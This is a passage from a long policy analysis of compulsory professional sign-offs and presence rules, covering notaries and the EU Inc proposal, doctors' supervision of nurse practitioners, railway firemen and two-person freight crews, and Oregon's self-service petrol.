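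The study compared different countries, so other national differences could explain part of the gap in fees. A notary's bill may cover drafting, advice and registration, while an English or American buyer pays several people for the same work. The study also counted the Netherlands as deregulated, although Dutch law still requires a notary. Its result is therefore better evidence for deregulating fees and entry than for abolishing the notary requirement. The Dutch corrections also cast some doubt on the claim of "no loss in quality", because they concerned flaws that customers would not have noticed. Lee's estimate is not independent support, because Lee and Schmid both co-wrote the study.

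A more fundamental criticism is that the study looked at the wrong thing. In *Regulating the conveyancing services market*, Arruñada argues that governments should concentrate on building and running land registers so good that most conveyancing services become unnecessary. How much a buyer needs a professional depends heavily on the register. Sweden has a reliable state register and no compulsory notary. Most American counties file deeds without confirming who owns the land, so buyers pay for a search of past deeds and for title insurance, which compensates them if someone else turns out to have a claim.

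### Remote online notarisation in the United States

American states have taken a different approach, dropping the requirement that the signer be physically present. A Virginia law allowed remote online notarisation from 2012, and most states followed, many of them during or after the Covid-19 pandemic. The signer joins a video call with a notary. Software checks an image of the signer's identity document, and the signer often has to answer questions drawn from credit and public records. The notary watches the person sign electronically and adds an electronic seal that reveals later changes to the file. Unlike with a paper notarisation, there is usually a recording, which the platform keeps for years.

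Online notarisation spares people the trip and lets one notary serve clients all over the country, but a notary must still attend every signing. In Florida, an online notary may charge $25, compared with $10 in person. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, the online service is worth the extra $15 if it saves at least half an hour.

The effect on fraud is unclear, because there are no good data comparing fraud rates before and after, and several other things changed in the same period. In a survey by the title insurers' trade association, 28% of title companies reported at least one attempt in 2023 by someone posing as a property's owner. The survey covers attempts in general, so it cannot show whether online notarisation makes them easier. A good forged licence can fool a notary who meets the impostor in person. An impostor on video can be abroad and may have bought the answers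 to the identity questions, but the recording at least gives investigators some evidence.

Germany's online procedure for founding companies provides limited evidence on whether people want to meet a notary in person. The procedure combines an electronic identity card, a secure electronic signature and a video system run by the Federal Chamber of Notaries. Deutscher Notarverein (2025), the German notaries' association, emphasises that the notary keeps all the usual duties. According to evidence submitted to the Bundestag, people in cities have adopted the procedure, but most rural clients prefer to meet the notary even when offered the online version. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from notaries, but it is plausible. It suggests that many people would choose to meet in person even if no rule required it.

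### The notaries' defence

Notaries in continental Europe argue that they prevent court disputes. Their deeds, known as authentic instruments, have special legal force. A court must generally accept that the people named appeared and made the statements recorded unless someone proves otherwise. In Germany and several other countries, a creditor can also enforce a suitable notarial deed without suing first. Some people would pay for these benefits voluntarily. But the deeds' special force comes from the law, which could grant it to deeds that people choose to have notarised without making notarisation compulsory.

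It is hard to test whether notaries reduce litigation by comparing the number of property lawsuits in Germany and the United States, because the two countries also differ in their registers, court costs and legal habits. Losses from bad titles are somewhat more informative. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that title insurers' losses and claims costs came to about 5% of premiums, or $50 of a $1,000 premium. A perfect extra check could save at most that $50, plus any losses the policy does not cover. Losses are low partly because insurers search the records and fix problems before the sale, so the figure is not evidence that checking is useless. Expensive checking can coexist with the light American form of notarisation, and a fair comparison should include the cost of that checking.

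England provides a better comparison for fraud, since it has a good register but no notary in ordinary house sales. The state compensates people who lose out through forged transfers, usually at a cost of less than £10 million a year. With roughly a million property sales a year, that is under £10 a sale. Solicitors and licensed conveyancers handle most English sales and check identities, so the comparison doesn't show how much fraud there would be without any professional involved. The compensation figure also leaves out victims' stress and delay. Still, preventing forgery could not by itself justify a compulsory notary's fee of several hundred pounds.

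The argument about money laundering is newer. CNUE (2025), the council of EU notaries' organisations, argues that anti-laundering systems depend on information notaries have checked, and that a lack of compulsory checks encourages criminals to use companies. British experience supports the second claim. For years, anyone could register a UK company online for £12 without proving who they were, and the register filled with false names and addresses. Parliament then tightened the law, and since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity, which they can do through a government app without a notary.

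The German record gives less support to the idea that a notary's presence is enough, because notaries there reported few suspicions of money laundering until the state specified what they must report. Every German property sale passes through a notary's office, yet the country's Financial Intelligence Unit, which collects these reports, received just 17 from notaries in 2019. In October 2020 a regulation listed warning signs that notaries must report, and the total for that year rose to 1,629. The low earlier figure does not mean notaries were careless, since their duty of confidentiality had held back reports before the rule, and the increase does not show that more laundering was stopped.

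Spanish notaries send the details of their deeds to a central database, where a specialised unit looks for suspicious patterns that no single notary could see. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international anti-laundering standards, praised this system in 2014. Much of the system's value comes from pooling standardised data, which a register could also do if it received equally reliable information.

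### The dispute over EU Inc

These arguments came together in a 2026 dispute over "EU Inc", a proposed company form available in every EU country alongside the national ones. On 18 March the European Commission published its draft regulation, *The 28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework* (2026). Founders would fill in a form on a central website, identify themselves electronically and use standard articles of association, the document that sets a company's internal rules. Software would compare the proposed name with existing companies and trademarks. The national business register would then complete the registration within 48 hours and for no more than €100.

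Under the draft, an administrative, judicial or notarial authority must still check each company before it exists. The Commission calls this check essential for preventing sham companies linked to tax evasion and money laundering. The €100 price would include it. Using the standard articles would also satisfy any national rule that requires a formal deed, so the notary would lose the drafting work. Founders could still use their own articles, but without the guaranteed price and deadline. Later share sales would need only an electronically signed agreement, a notice to the company and an entry in its digital share register, whereas German law now requires a notary for share sales in an ordinary private limited company.

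If a careful compulsory check costs a notary more than the EU's €100 cap, notaries will have to subsidise it from other work, rush it or leave it to a public registrar. American notaries' fees are also capped at a low level, and they check very little. The EU cap is easier to defend because the standard articles leave little to read, but it would be harder to defend for a company with several foreign owners and a complicated structure.

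Notaries' bodies objected quickly. Agence Europe's *Council of Notariats of EU concerned about proposed 28th regime for companies* (2026) reports CNUE's view that EU Inc would compete unfairly with national company forms and start "a race to the bottom". In May, Deutscher Notarverein (2026) questioned the proposal's legal basis and asked to keep the existing EU standard of checks, with public authorities and registers able to take part in share transfers. Germany's Federal Chamber of Notaries warned in June of abuse, money laundering and sanctions breaches, according to dpa-AFX's *Notare warnen vor 'EU Inc.'* (2026). These bodies have an interest in the outcome, as do the start-ups on the other side. Their strongest point is about share transfers, since checking a company's founders does little good if someone else can buy it soon afterwards without being checked.

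Business groups mostly welcomed the draft. German Startup Association's *Position Paper on the European Commission's Proposal for an EU Inc* (2026) calls it a significant first step, and Allied For Startups and European Startup Network's *AFS and ESN Joint Position on the EU Inc. Proposal* (2026) describes it as a "minimum viable product". In *Beurkundungspflichten modernisieren, Startup-Finanzierung vereinfachen* (2026), Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, accepts that notarisation serves legal certainty and prevents abuse, but says that the rules for raising capital and transferring shares often make financing slow and expensive. It wants Germany to expand digital notarisation rather than abolish notarisation.

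The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on 23 October. It kept the 48 hours and the €100 but dropped the central digital register, according to EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026). That disappointed the founders' campaign behind EU Inc, which had listed one central registry among its main demands in Tech.eu's *100 days to save EU Inc* (2026). KNB, the Dutch notaries' association, kept its major objections, according to Mr. Online's *EU-landen steunen nieuwe EU Inc, notarissen vrezen gebrekkige controles* (2026).

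EU Inc is not yet law. The European Parliament had provisionally scheduled a plenary session on it for 12 November, but its research service's summaries of that month's two sessions, EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026) and a second EPRS round-up, mention no vote on it. In October, Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) had already described adoption within the year as difficult.

### What digital identity and registers can now do

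Much of a notary's work is checking facts that a computer can look up. The EU Inc draft therefore splits the job into parts, and the same can be done for a house sale.

| Part of the notary's job | What can do it now | What may still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm who is signing | Electronic identity and signature | Stolen credentials and people without digital identity |
| Confirm who owns the property or company | A reliable, up-to-date register | Conflicting claims and errors in the register |
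| Draft the document | A standard template | Unusual terms |
| Check names, sanctions and disqualified directors | Searches across linked databases | Doubtful matches and hidden owners |
| Judge understanding and free will | Little that is dependable | Most of the task |
| Tell the tax office and other authorities | Automatic data transfer | Exceptions |

The fifth row is the best argument for keeping a person. An electronic signature shows that someone used the right credentials, but that person may be a son holding his confused mother's phone. A notary who speaks to her alone might notice. The risk of such misuse is much greater when an elderly owner gives away a house than when three founders adopt standard articles of association, so a single rule for both makes little sense. The Commission's draft already allows authorities to require physical presence in exceptional cases, for example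 to prevent identity misuse or check legal capacity.

Germany is keeping notaries but digitising the work around them. Bundesnotarkammer's *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Digitalisierung des Vollzugs von Immobilienverträgen* (2026) welcomes a draft law under which notaries, courts and authorities would process property contracts electronically, avoiding millions of letters and much repeated typing. Because German law fixes notaries' fees, notaries would keep most of the savings from reduced staff time as extra income until the legislature lowers the fees.

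## Doctors' sign-off on nurse practitioners: a test of required supervision

Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with at least a master's degree who examine patients, diagnose illnesses, order tests and prescribe drugs. The United States had 375,650 of them in January 2026, according to KFF's *Total Number of Nurse Practitioners* (2026). In some states they may treat patients only under a written agreement with a doctor, usually called a collaborative practice agreement. Other states have dropped this requirement at different times, so researchers can compare care with and without it, and few other required sign-offs have been studied as much.

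The profession's national association, AANP, wants every state to drop the sign-off requirement. AANP's *State Practice Environment* (2026) sorts the states into three groups. In full-practice states, nurse practitioners answer only to the state nursing board. Reduced-practice states require a career-long agreement with another health professional or limit where nurse practitioners may do certain work. Restricted-practice states require career-long supervision, delegation or team management. By July 2026, 27 states and Washington, D.C., had full practice, according to *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (Cortigiano, 2026). A research brief from the libertarian Cato Institute uses a looser definition and counts 34.

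Many states that let nurse practitioners work independently still require a supervised period first. In Wisconsin, whose new law took effect on 1 September 2026, a nurse must complete 3,840 hours as a registered nurse and another 3,840 in an advanced role with a doctor or dentist available for consultation. The *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update* (Phillips, 2026) lists periods from 750 hours in Colorado to 6,240 in Arkansas. Nine states reported problems running these schemes, including too few willing supervisors and high fees.

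Doctors' organisations defend supervision mainly by arguing that nurse practitioners train for about half as long as doctors. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Restrictions to Care*, which opposes the agreements, lists other arguments from supporters, who say that an agreement gives new nurse practitioners a mentor, sets out who is responsible for what and helps to manage liability. These benefits depend on what the doctor does under the agreement.

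### What the agreement contains and costs

Some agreements require nothing of the doctor. Ritter (2018), in *Exploring Collaborative Practice Agreements Between Nurse Practitioners And Physicians*, surveyed nurse practitioners in Florida and found that 24% had an agreement with no terms of collaboration. Ten per cent paid a doctor for their agreement, and those who paid were more likely to have one without terms. On paper, nurses who paid for such an agreement were paying for permission to work, though the doctor may still have helped them informally.

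A larger survey had more favourable results. In 2017, Martin and Alexander questioned 8,701 advanced practice nurses in 29 states, about 80% of them nurse practitioners, for *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*. Nearly 94% had discussed a case with a doctor on their team in the previous month. Formal supervision was less common. About half met their supervising doctor in person at least monthly, and 57% said the doctor reviewed their records. Much of the collaboration may therefore be ordinary teamwork that would continue without the rule.

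One in five respondents said they or their employer paid a fee. Only about 4% paid a continuing fee themselves, and their median payment was $500 a month. Fees were much more common in practices run by nurses (54%) than in those run by doctors (10%), and more common in rural areas (27%) than in cities (17%). A doctor who already works beside a nurse can supervise as part of the job, but a clinic with no doctor has to pay an outside doctor to sign off.

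Current price figures come from firms that match nurses with doctors, which have an interest in making the fee look like a normal business cost. DirectShifts' *NP Collaborative Practice Agreements* (2026) gives $400 to $2,500 a month, with most agreements between $500 and $1,200. One home-visit programme pays about $400 for roughly an hour of the doctor's time, well above what most employed doctors earn in an hour, though part of it compensates for the risk of being sued. DirectShifts also warns employers against paying full price for a doctor who signs but does little review.

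According to DirectShifts, fees are highest in states that limit how many nurses a doctor may supervise and require the doctor to be nearby. The worked market example predicts this. Texas allows up to seven nurses per doctor, so a doctor who charged seven nurses $1,000 a month each would collect $84,000 a year. How much of that is economic rent depends on how much work and risk the doctor takes on.

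The fee is small when spread over many patients. A nurse practitioner who pays $1,000 a month for the agreement and sees 300 patients in that time needs $3.33 a visit to cover it. The more serious problem arises when no doctor will sign, or when one withdraws and every nurse under that agreement loses the right to prescribe.

In 2026, Georgia's medical board wanted to protect patients at the growing number of clinics that offer intravenous drips, Teegardin (2026) reports in *Nurses concerned about Georgia medical board’s announcement on IV clinics*. Its new interpretation of existing law barred nurse practitioners from paying their supervising doctors, according to WSB-TV's *Nurse practitioners say new guidance from state may end up closing down* (2026). "Nobody's going to consult for free," one clinic owner said. WABE's *Nurses warn that new interpretation of Georgia law will mean less care*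 reports that, according to the director of the state nursing board, payment was the foundation of these supervision agreements and doctors were already ending them or considering it.

The medical board identified a real conflict of interest, because a supervisor who depends on a nurse's fee has a reason not to object to the nurse's work. But banning the fee while keeping the requirement leaves nurse-owned clinics dependent on doctors who will accept legal risk without pay. A state could avoid both problems by paying supervisors itself or by no longer requiring supervision of experienced nurses.

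### Who keeps the agreement once it is optional

The first half of the removal test is about demand. AANP's *Full Practice Authority and Time-in-Practice Requirements* (2025) reports surveys of 7,251 full-time nurse practitioners in full-practice states. In states without a supervised starting period, 32% still had an agreement, compared with 54% in states with one, partly because some nurse practitioners there were still completing it.

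In states with no starting period, the share of nurses with an agreement fell from 55% in the first five years of full practice to 31% after more than ten. This slow decline suggests that many of the early agreements were due to habit, old contracts and hospital bylaws. Among nurses in these states who gave reasons for still having an agreement, 80% said their employer required it and 14% mentioned insurers.

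The figures show that some employers still want the agreements, but not why. A hospital may value the doctor's advice, or it may only want someone to share the blame in a lawsuit. Another law may also require a doctor's involvement after a state repeals its own requirement. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, covers nurse practitioners' services only when they work in collaboration with a doctor. Reynolds (2026), in *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians*, reports that lawyers advise clinics to revise their agreements instead of ending them, because Wisconsin's new licence may not satisfy this rule.

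### Jobs, pay and prices after supervision ends

After states stopped requiring doctors to supervise nurse practitioners, employers wanted to hire more of them but had trouble finding them. *Occupational Licensing and the Healthcare Labor Market* (Dillender, Lo Sasso and colleagues, 2022) compares states that changed their laws between 2010 and 2019 with states that did not. Job advertisements for nurse practitioners rose by about 30%, starting two years after the change. Nurse practitioners' earnings also rose, but their total employment did not, and their hours increased only slightly. More of them became self-employed, and some moved from hospitals to outpatient clinics.

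Dillender and colleagues conclude that the supply of nurse practitioners responds very slowly, because a new one needs years of training. Ending the requirement for a doctor's signature removed one bottleneck, but the number of nurse practitioners then limited output. The country had about 200,000 full-time-equivalent nurse practitioners in 2017, and KFF now reports 375,650. The two counts are not fully comparable, but they suggest that supply can grow a good deal within a decade.

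The evidence that ending supervision improves access is weaker than supporters of reform tend to imply. Of the earlier studies Dillender and colleagues review, one found more frequent check-ups after supervision ended, while another found no change in how many patients primary care nurse practitioners saw. The evidence on prices is more favourable to reform. One study found that routine check-ups for children became 3 to 16% cheaper, and another found that outpatient care for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, cost 17% less.

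Doctors seem to have lost little income. Two older studies found that their earnings fell, but *New evidence on the labor market effects of scope of practice laws* (Bhai and Mitchell, 2025) found no effect on doctors' earnings between 2010 and 2019 and no change in what Medicare paid them. It also found that nurse practitioners' earnings rose, as they did in the study by Dillender and colleagues. The lack of effect on doctors' earnings makes it unlikely that supervision was a large source of income for doctors as a whole. It could still have been one for the minority who sold signatures, since losing a $12,000 agreement would hardly affect the profession's average earnings.

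States can also keep supervision but raise or remove the limit on how many nurse practitioners each doctor can supervise. Smith and Markowitz (2025), in *Nurse practitioner oversight ratios and labor market outcomes*, found that removing the limits in New York, Nevada and Pennsylvania had little effect on the number of nurse practitioners. In New York, where they also examined wages and hours, they found no effect on either. Most doctors were probably already below the limit, so removing it would not have affected them. The result does not rule out DirectShifts' claim about fees, because a limit could raise the price of an agreement without reducing the number of nurse practitioners.

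### Signs of harm

The second half of the removal test is whether harm rises. Research by Sara Markowitz and Andrew Smith, summarised in the Cato Institute brief, found that the number of malpractice payouts by nurse practitioners did not change after states dropped supervision. Disciplinary reports against them for unsafe care or improper prescribing did not change either, and payouts by doctors fell.

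These records show who was responsible, but they capture only part of the harm. Many injured patients never sue, and a lawsuit can take years. Doctors' payouts may also have fallen because patients injured by a nurse no longer have a supervising doctor to sue. The research is therefore good evidence against a large increase in serious, provable errors, but weaker evidence about the ordinary quality of care.

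*The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025) studied patients using a national survey of medical care from 2010 to 2019. After supervision ended, people with three or more chronic conditions visited nurse practitioners more and primary care doctors less. Diagnoses of arthritis, diabetes and high blood pressure increased. Patients rated their own health slightly lower, and those at highest risk went to emergency departments more often, though hospital admissions did not change.

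The lower ratings are hard to interpret, because someone who has just learned that they have diabetes may report worse health even if treatment will help. The rise in emergency visits is harder to explain by nurse practitioners simply finding more disease. Ahn also found that nurse practitioners prescribed more drugs, and found little evidence that they followed antibiotic guidelines more closely. An earlier study, by contrast, found better self-rated health and fewer emergency visits. Together, the studies give no clear answer on patients' overall health, and any effect is probably modest.

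The most serious harm came from a change in doctors' behaviour. Between 2006 and 2018, nearly a third of states let nurse practitioners prescribe controlled drugs, such as opioids, without a doctor. Currie, Li and Schnell (2023), in *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing*, found that general practitioners in those states then prescribed more opioids and more controlled anti-anxiety drugs. They also gave more patients both kinds on the same day, which federal guidelines strongly advise against, and fatal overdoses rose.

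Currie and colleagues attribute this to competition, arguing that doctors who risked losing patients to nurse practitioners became more willing to prescribe the drugs patients asked for. Three findings support this explanation. The increase was larger where there were more nurse practitioners per general practitioner, and prescribing did not change among specialists who did not compete with them or for drugs that the new laws did not affect. A law professor, Benjamin McMichael, had reported that independence for nurse practitioners reduced doctors' opioid prescribing, but Currie and colleagues say differences in method fully account for the disagreement.

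This harm came from doctors' prescriptions, so malpractice records for nurse practitioners could not have shown it. The reform, as states carried it out, did cause this harm. But that is a poor reason to require supervision of nurse practitioners, because the rule would also protect doctors from competition in all the treatments where competition does no damage. Monitoring every prescriber's opioid prescriptions would address the danger more directly.

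### Nurse practitioners and doctors in emergency departments

The strongest evidence in favour of doctors comes from hospitals for military veterans. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration, a federal agency, let its nurse practitioners work without supervision regardless of state law. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026) studied 1.1 million visits to 44 of the agency's emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020.

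Departments gave nurse practitioners healthier patients, so a direct comparison with doctors would have been misleading. Patients who saw a nurse practitioner stayed for 120 minutes on average and cost $813, against 175 minutes and $978 for those who saw a doctor. Chan and Chen instead used the number of nurse practitioners on duty, which varied from day to day for reasons unrelated to who fell ill. Patients who arrived when more of them were working were more likely to see one. By comparing similar times at the same hospital, Chan and Chen could estimate how seeing a nurse practitioner rather than a doctor affected otherwise similar patients.

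On average, seeing a nurse practitioner lengthened the visit by 11%, or 18 minutes, and raised its cost by 7%, or $66. Hospital stays within 30 days that better care might have avoided rose by 20%, or 0.25 percentage points, which is one extra stay for every 400 patients. Chan and Chen found no significant effect on deaths, but their range of uncertainty runs from a fall of 0.34 percentage points to a rise of 0.11. The average death rate was 1.2%, so there could still be a meaningful difference in either direction.

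Nurse practitioners compensated for uncertainty by ordering more scans and X-rays and consulting specialists 11% more often. They also prescribed fewer opioids and more antibiotics, which is a sensible way to err if giving an opioid needlessly is worse than withholding one that is needed, while the opposite holds for antibiotics. This caution made visits longer and more expensive.

Chan and Chen estimate that giving a quarter of all emergency cases to nurse practitioners would add $197 million a year to the agency's medical spending, with a 95% range from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million. Nurse practitioners earn about half as much as doctors, so the net cost would be $129 million if each could replace one doctor. If nurse practitioners took only the least complex quarter of cases, the net cost would fall to $29 million.

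Performance varied more within each profession than between the two. Chan and Chen ranked people by the total spending that followed from their care, including later preventable hospital stays. In 38% of random pairs of one nurse practitioner and one doctor, the nurse practitioner did better, compared with the 50% expected if the professions performed equally. Hospitals made little use of these individual differences. Within each profession, pay and the difficulty of assigned cases had almost no relation to performance.

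### What the emergency study implies for supervision

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organisation, uses the study in its campaign against independent practice. But every nurse practitioner in the study already worked unsupervised, so it compares nurse practitioners with doctors, not supervised nurse practitioners with unsupervised ones. Chan makes this distinction in an interview that the AMA published, Smith's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*. He says that asking what happens when a state changes its law is different from asking what happens when a patient sees a nurse practitioner. He would like research on whether supervision, collaboration or further training narrows the gap.

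One result in the study suggests that having a doctor nearby does little unless that doctor looks at the case. Each department had to have at least one doctor on duty at all times, yet the results for nurse practitioners' patients did not depend on how good those doctors were. Chan and Chen also mention research by Currie and Zhang, who found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the agency's primary care may have performed no worse than doctors when most of them worked under supervision. But primary care patients are also less ill, so the comparison can't show whether supervision made the difference.

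Signing an agreement with no terms does nothing to close the gap between nurse practitioners and doctors, but a doctor's review that did close it could easily be worth its cost in an emergency department. Chan and Chen value a hospital stay at $19,220, so one extra stay per 400 patients adds about $48 a visit. The extra emergency costs of $66 bring the gap to $114. At an assumed $150 an hour for a doctor's time, a 15-minute review would cost $37.50 and pay for itself if it closed a third of the gap.

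### Simple and complex cases

The gap in time and cost grew with the difficulty of the case, but the gap in preventable hospital stays moved the other way.

| Patients | Length of visit | Cost of visit | Preventable hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11% longer | 7% higher | 0.25 percentage points higher |
| Less complex cases | Small or no increase | Small or no increase | Higher |
| Most complex quarter | 28% longer | 12% higher | No significant difference |
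| Most severe conditions | 99% longer | 25% higher | 3 percentage points lower |

For the most severe conditions, such as heart attacks and kidney failure, nurse practitioners kept patients almost twice as long as doctors did and were 26 percentage points more likely to admit them to hospital. This caution was expensive, but it may explain why fewer patients later had an avoidable hospital stay. In simpler cases, nurse practitioners spent little extra, but more patients came back. Chan and Chen's results support giving nurse practitioners the simpler cases to save money, but don't show that these cases are free of risk.

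For complex emergency care, the evidence supports involving a doctor in particular cases. A hospital can do this by sending the sickest patients to doctors or by requiring a consultation for certain conditions, and the veterans' hospitals already assigned most severe cases to doctors. Hospitals paid for each service have less reason to do this because, as Chan points out in the AMA interview, they do not bear the full cost when a patient has to return. A legal rule could make sense for those hospitals if it named the cases and the doctor's task. Wisconsin's law partly does this by still requiring nurses who use invasive techniques for pain to work with a pain specialist, unless they practise in a hospital or have hospital privileges.

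For routine primary care by experienced nurse practitioners, a compulsory career-long agreement is hard to justify. The studies of law changes found no rise in malpractice payouts or discipline, and the evidence on patients' health is mixed. The emergency results may not apply to primary care, since the patients were mostly older men and sicker than those in an ordinary clinic. Still, a $1,000 monthly agreement would pay for itself if the doctor's review prevented one $19,220 hospital stay every 19 months, or about one per 5,800 visits. States that want this benefit could require doctors to check a set number of records, rather than just sign an agreement, and measure whether the checks prevent anything.

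The case for supervising beginners is better. In the veterans' hospitals, the gap in length of visit halved among staff who had treated about 108 more cases of the same condition, though the gap in preventable hospital stays did not shrink. The finding on length of visit gives some support to supervised starting periods, which AANP says no evidence supports. But it concerns practice with real cases, and a year under an absent doctor's signature would not necessarily teach as much as a year with a doctor who discusses the cases.

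## Rules that a person must be present: trains, petrol pumps and driverless vehicles

Some rules require a person to be physically present, usually beside a machine that does most of the work, whereas a doctor can sign a nurse practitioner's agreement from another town. Critics call many of these rules featherbedding, which means requiring more workers than a task needs. But people often disagree about how many workers a task needs, because an extra person may do almost nothing for years and then prevent a disaster.

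### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire and watched the boiler while the engineer drove, but a diesel has no fire to feed. Time magazine reported that the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad hired one engineer for each of the seven diesels it bought in the 1930s. The railroad also installed a "dead man's control", which stops the train if the engineer lets go of the throttle. Its 1927 agreement with its workers required two men in ordinary locomotives only. The firemen's union objected, and in 1937 the railroads agreed nationally to carry firemen on most diesels.

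The agreement exempted yard locomotives with less than 90,000 pounds on their driving wheels, and General Electric soon sold a model that weighed 88,000 pounds. Railroads were buying small locomotives partly to avoid paying a fireman, and the cost of that choice would not appear in payroll figures. The union contested even these locomotives. The Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 061 Report* covers a dispute in 1947 and 1948 over three 88,000-pound locomotives that the Pennsylvania Railroad ran without firemen.

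The unions argued that a fireman was a second lookout who could take over if the engineer fell ill. The railroads replied that featherbedding of all kinds cost them $500 million a year, as Time reported, or about 5% of their revenue. In 1959 they proposed a complete revision of the work rules. A presidential commission studied the question for 13 months and considered firemen unnecessary on all but passenger trains, according to The Harvard Crimson (1963). It recommended removing most of the jobs by not replacing men who left, and paying benefits to the junior men who would have to go. The Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 154 Report* notes that the commission's union members dissented or filed separate statements.

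To avert a national strike, Congress ordered binding arbitration in August 1963. That November the arbitrators ruled that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains were "not necessary", in the words Time quoted, and that railroads should phase them out. Railroads could dismiss firemen with under two years' service, with severance pay, and move those with two to ten years to comparable work. Those with more than ten years could generally stay until they retired or were promoted. The arbitrators sent the other disputed question, crew size, back to local negotiation, according to the National Mediation Board (1964).

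The award lasted about two years, and the two sides were soon in court over what should replace it. It took 35 years in all to settle the future of the fireman's job, which had lost its original purpose. In July 1972 the two sides agreed to turn it into a training post for future engineers. The United Transportation Union's *Mediation Agreement* (1972) preserved the protective guarantees of firemen who entered training.

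Most of these requirements came from union contracts rather than statutes, though some states, including Arkansas, had laws setting the size of train crews. The phase-out was expensive because railroads kept paying men they considered unnecessary. But the cost fell as those men retired, and few long-serving workers lost their livelihood.

### The two-person freight crew

Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Usually an engineer drives and a conductor manages the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, made two crew members the default legal minimum.

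The rule has exceptions. Small and regional railroads may continue one-person services that were at least two years old when the rule took effect, even if they carry hazardous cargo. They may also start new one-person services that don't carry it. For either, they must notify the FRA, adopt safety procedures and fit an alerter, a device that stops the train if the engineer fails to respond. The largest railroads, and smaller ones that want to start carrying hazardous cargo with one person, need the FRA's approval, for which they must show that the service would be at least as safe as with two people.

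The FRA's evidence for the rule is mostly indirect. Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, and the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. Research reports described how engineers and conductors catch each other's mistakes. Railway workers also described close calls. In one, the engineer's horn and bell failed to warn a small child on the track, and the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and saved the child.

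The case against the rule rests largely on the lack of evidence that a second crew member makes trains safer. In 2019 the FRA withdrew an earlier proposal because it had no reliable data showing whether one-person crews were more or less safe. Judge Branch, who dissented in the 2026 case, noted that the FRA still could not point to one accident caused by having one person instead of two. The debate began after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, killing 47 people, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed. Reuters also cites the derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, as background to the rule, but that train had three people aboard.

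It is hard to justify a second person on every train by rare disasters alone. As a rough calculation, suppose a conductor costs $150,000 a year and preventing a death is worth $13 million, close to the figure US transport regulators use. Preventing one disaster as deadly as Lac-Mégantic every decade would then be worth $61 million a year, enough to pay about 400 conductors. Tripling that to account for damage and clean-up would pay for about 1,200, but American freight railroads have tens of thousands of people on their train crews. The case is stronger for trains carrying oil or toxic chemicals, where one error can kill many people living beside the track.

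The FRA estimated the rule's cost at only $6.6 million over ten years. It counted no extra wages because the large railroads already use two people on their main lines. That is reasonable for the first few years, but it leaves out the savings railroads would forgo if better train control later made one person enough. The court's majority answered that railroads could still apply for approval to use one-person crews. The rule's cost will depend on how often the FRA grants that approval, and large railroads have little experience with one-person crews to support their applications.

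On 11 August 2026 the court upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority decided that the FRA had acted reasonably within its powers, a much lower standard than showing that two-person crews are safer. The engineers' union, BLET, praised the Trump administration for defending a rule issued under President Biden. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* objected that one-person crews had been operating safely and that Congress had declined to set a minimum.

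### Who pumps the petrol

Petrol stations are a cleaner test because the task is simple and prices are public. Oregon banned self-service in 1951, citing dangers such as drivers slipping on wet ground, according to Convenience Store News' *Oregon Lifts Ban on Self-Service Gas* (2023). New Jersey had banned it in 1949. Oregon began relaxing its ban in counties with fewer than 40,000 people, first at night and then, from 2018, at any hour in the east of the state. In August 2023 it allowed self-service everywhere, leaving New Jersey as the only state with a ban.

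The best price estimate comes from Oregon's decision to allow self-service in rural counties. *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices* (Melo, 2023), a Cato Institute brief, compared daily prices in the state's small and large counties from 2016 to 2019 and found that allowing self-service lowered prices by an average of 4.4 cents a gallon. That is 53 cents on a 12-gallon fill and about $90 a year for a household with three drivers, according to Reason's *Study*.

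The size of the effect is plausible, since an attendant who earns $16 an hour and serves 30 cars an hour, at 12 gallons each, adds 4.4 cents to the cost of a gallon. New Jersey drivers buy roughly 4 billion gallons a year, so the same effect there would cost them about $175 million a year. That figure is uncertain because a busy motorway station can spread an attendant's wages over more fuel than a rural station in Oregon can.

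Simple comparisons between states are much less informative. The motoring club AAA doubted that self-service would make petrol cheaper, and the prices in East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023) seem to support this. A gallon cost $4.77 in Portland and $5.03 across the river in Vancouver, Washington, where drivers had long served themselves. But Washington also had a higher fuel tax and a new charge on carbon emissions.

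Oregon's 2023 law can't provide a second clean price test because stations in the more populous counties may convert only half their pumps to self-service and must charge the same at self-service and attended pumps, according to Missoula Current's *Self-serve gas comes to Oregon's big cities*. Drivers who pump their own petrol therefore help to pay for attendants they do not use. Sloan (2023), in *Local gas stations, customers mostly positive about new self-serve pumps*, found early reactions encouraging but did not count how many drivers still chose an attendant. Such a count would not show how many would pay extra for one.

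Full service has basically disappeared in the 48 states that had already left the choice to the market, according to Reason's *Oregon Partially Repeals Ban on Adults Fueling Their Own Cars*, which suggests that few drivers would pay extra for it. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, though, nearly three-quarters of New Jersey residents said they preferred to have someone else pump their petrol. People may like the service without being willing to pay what it costs, and New Jersey's drivers have never had to choose between full service and self-service at different prices.

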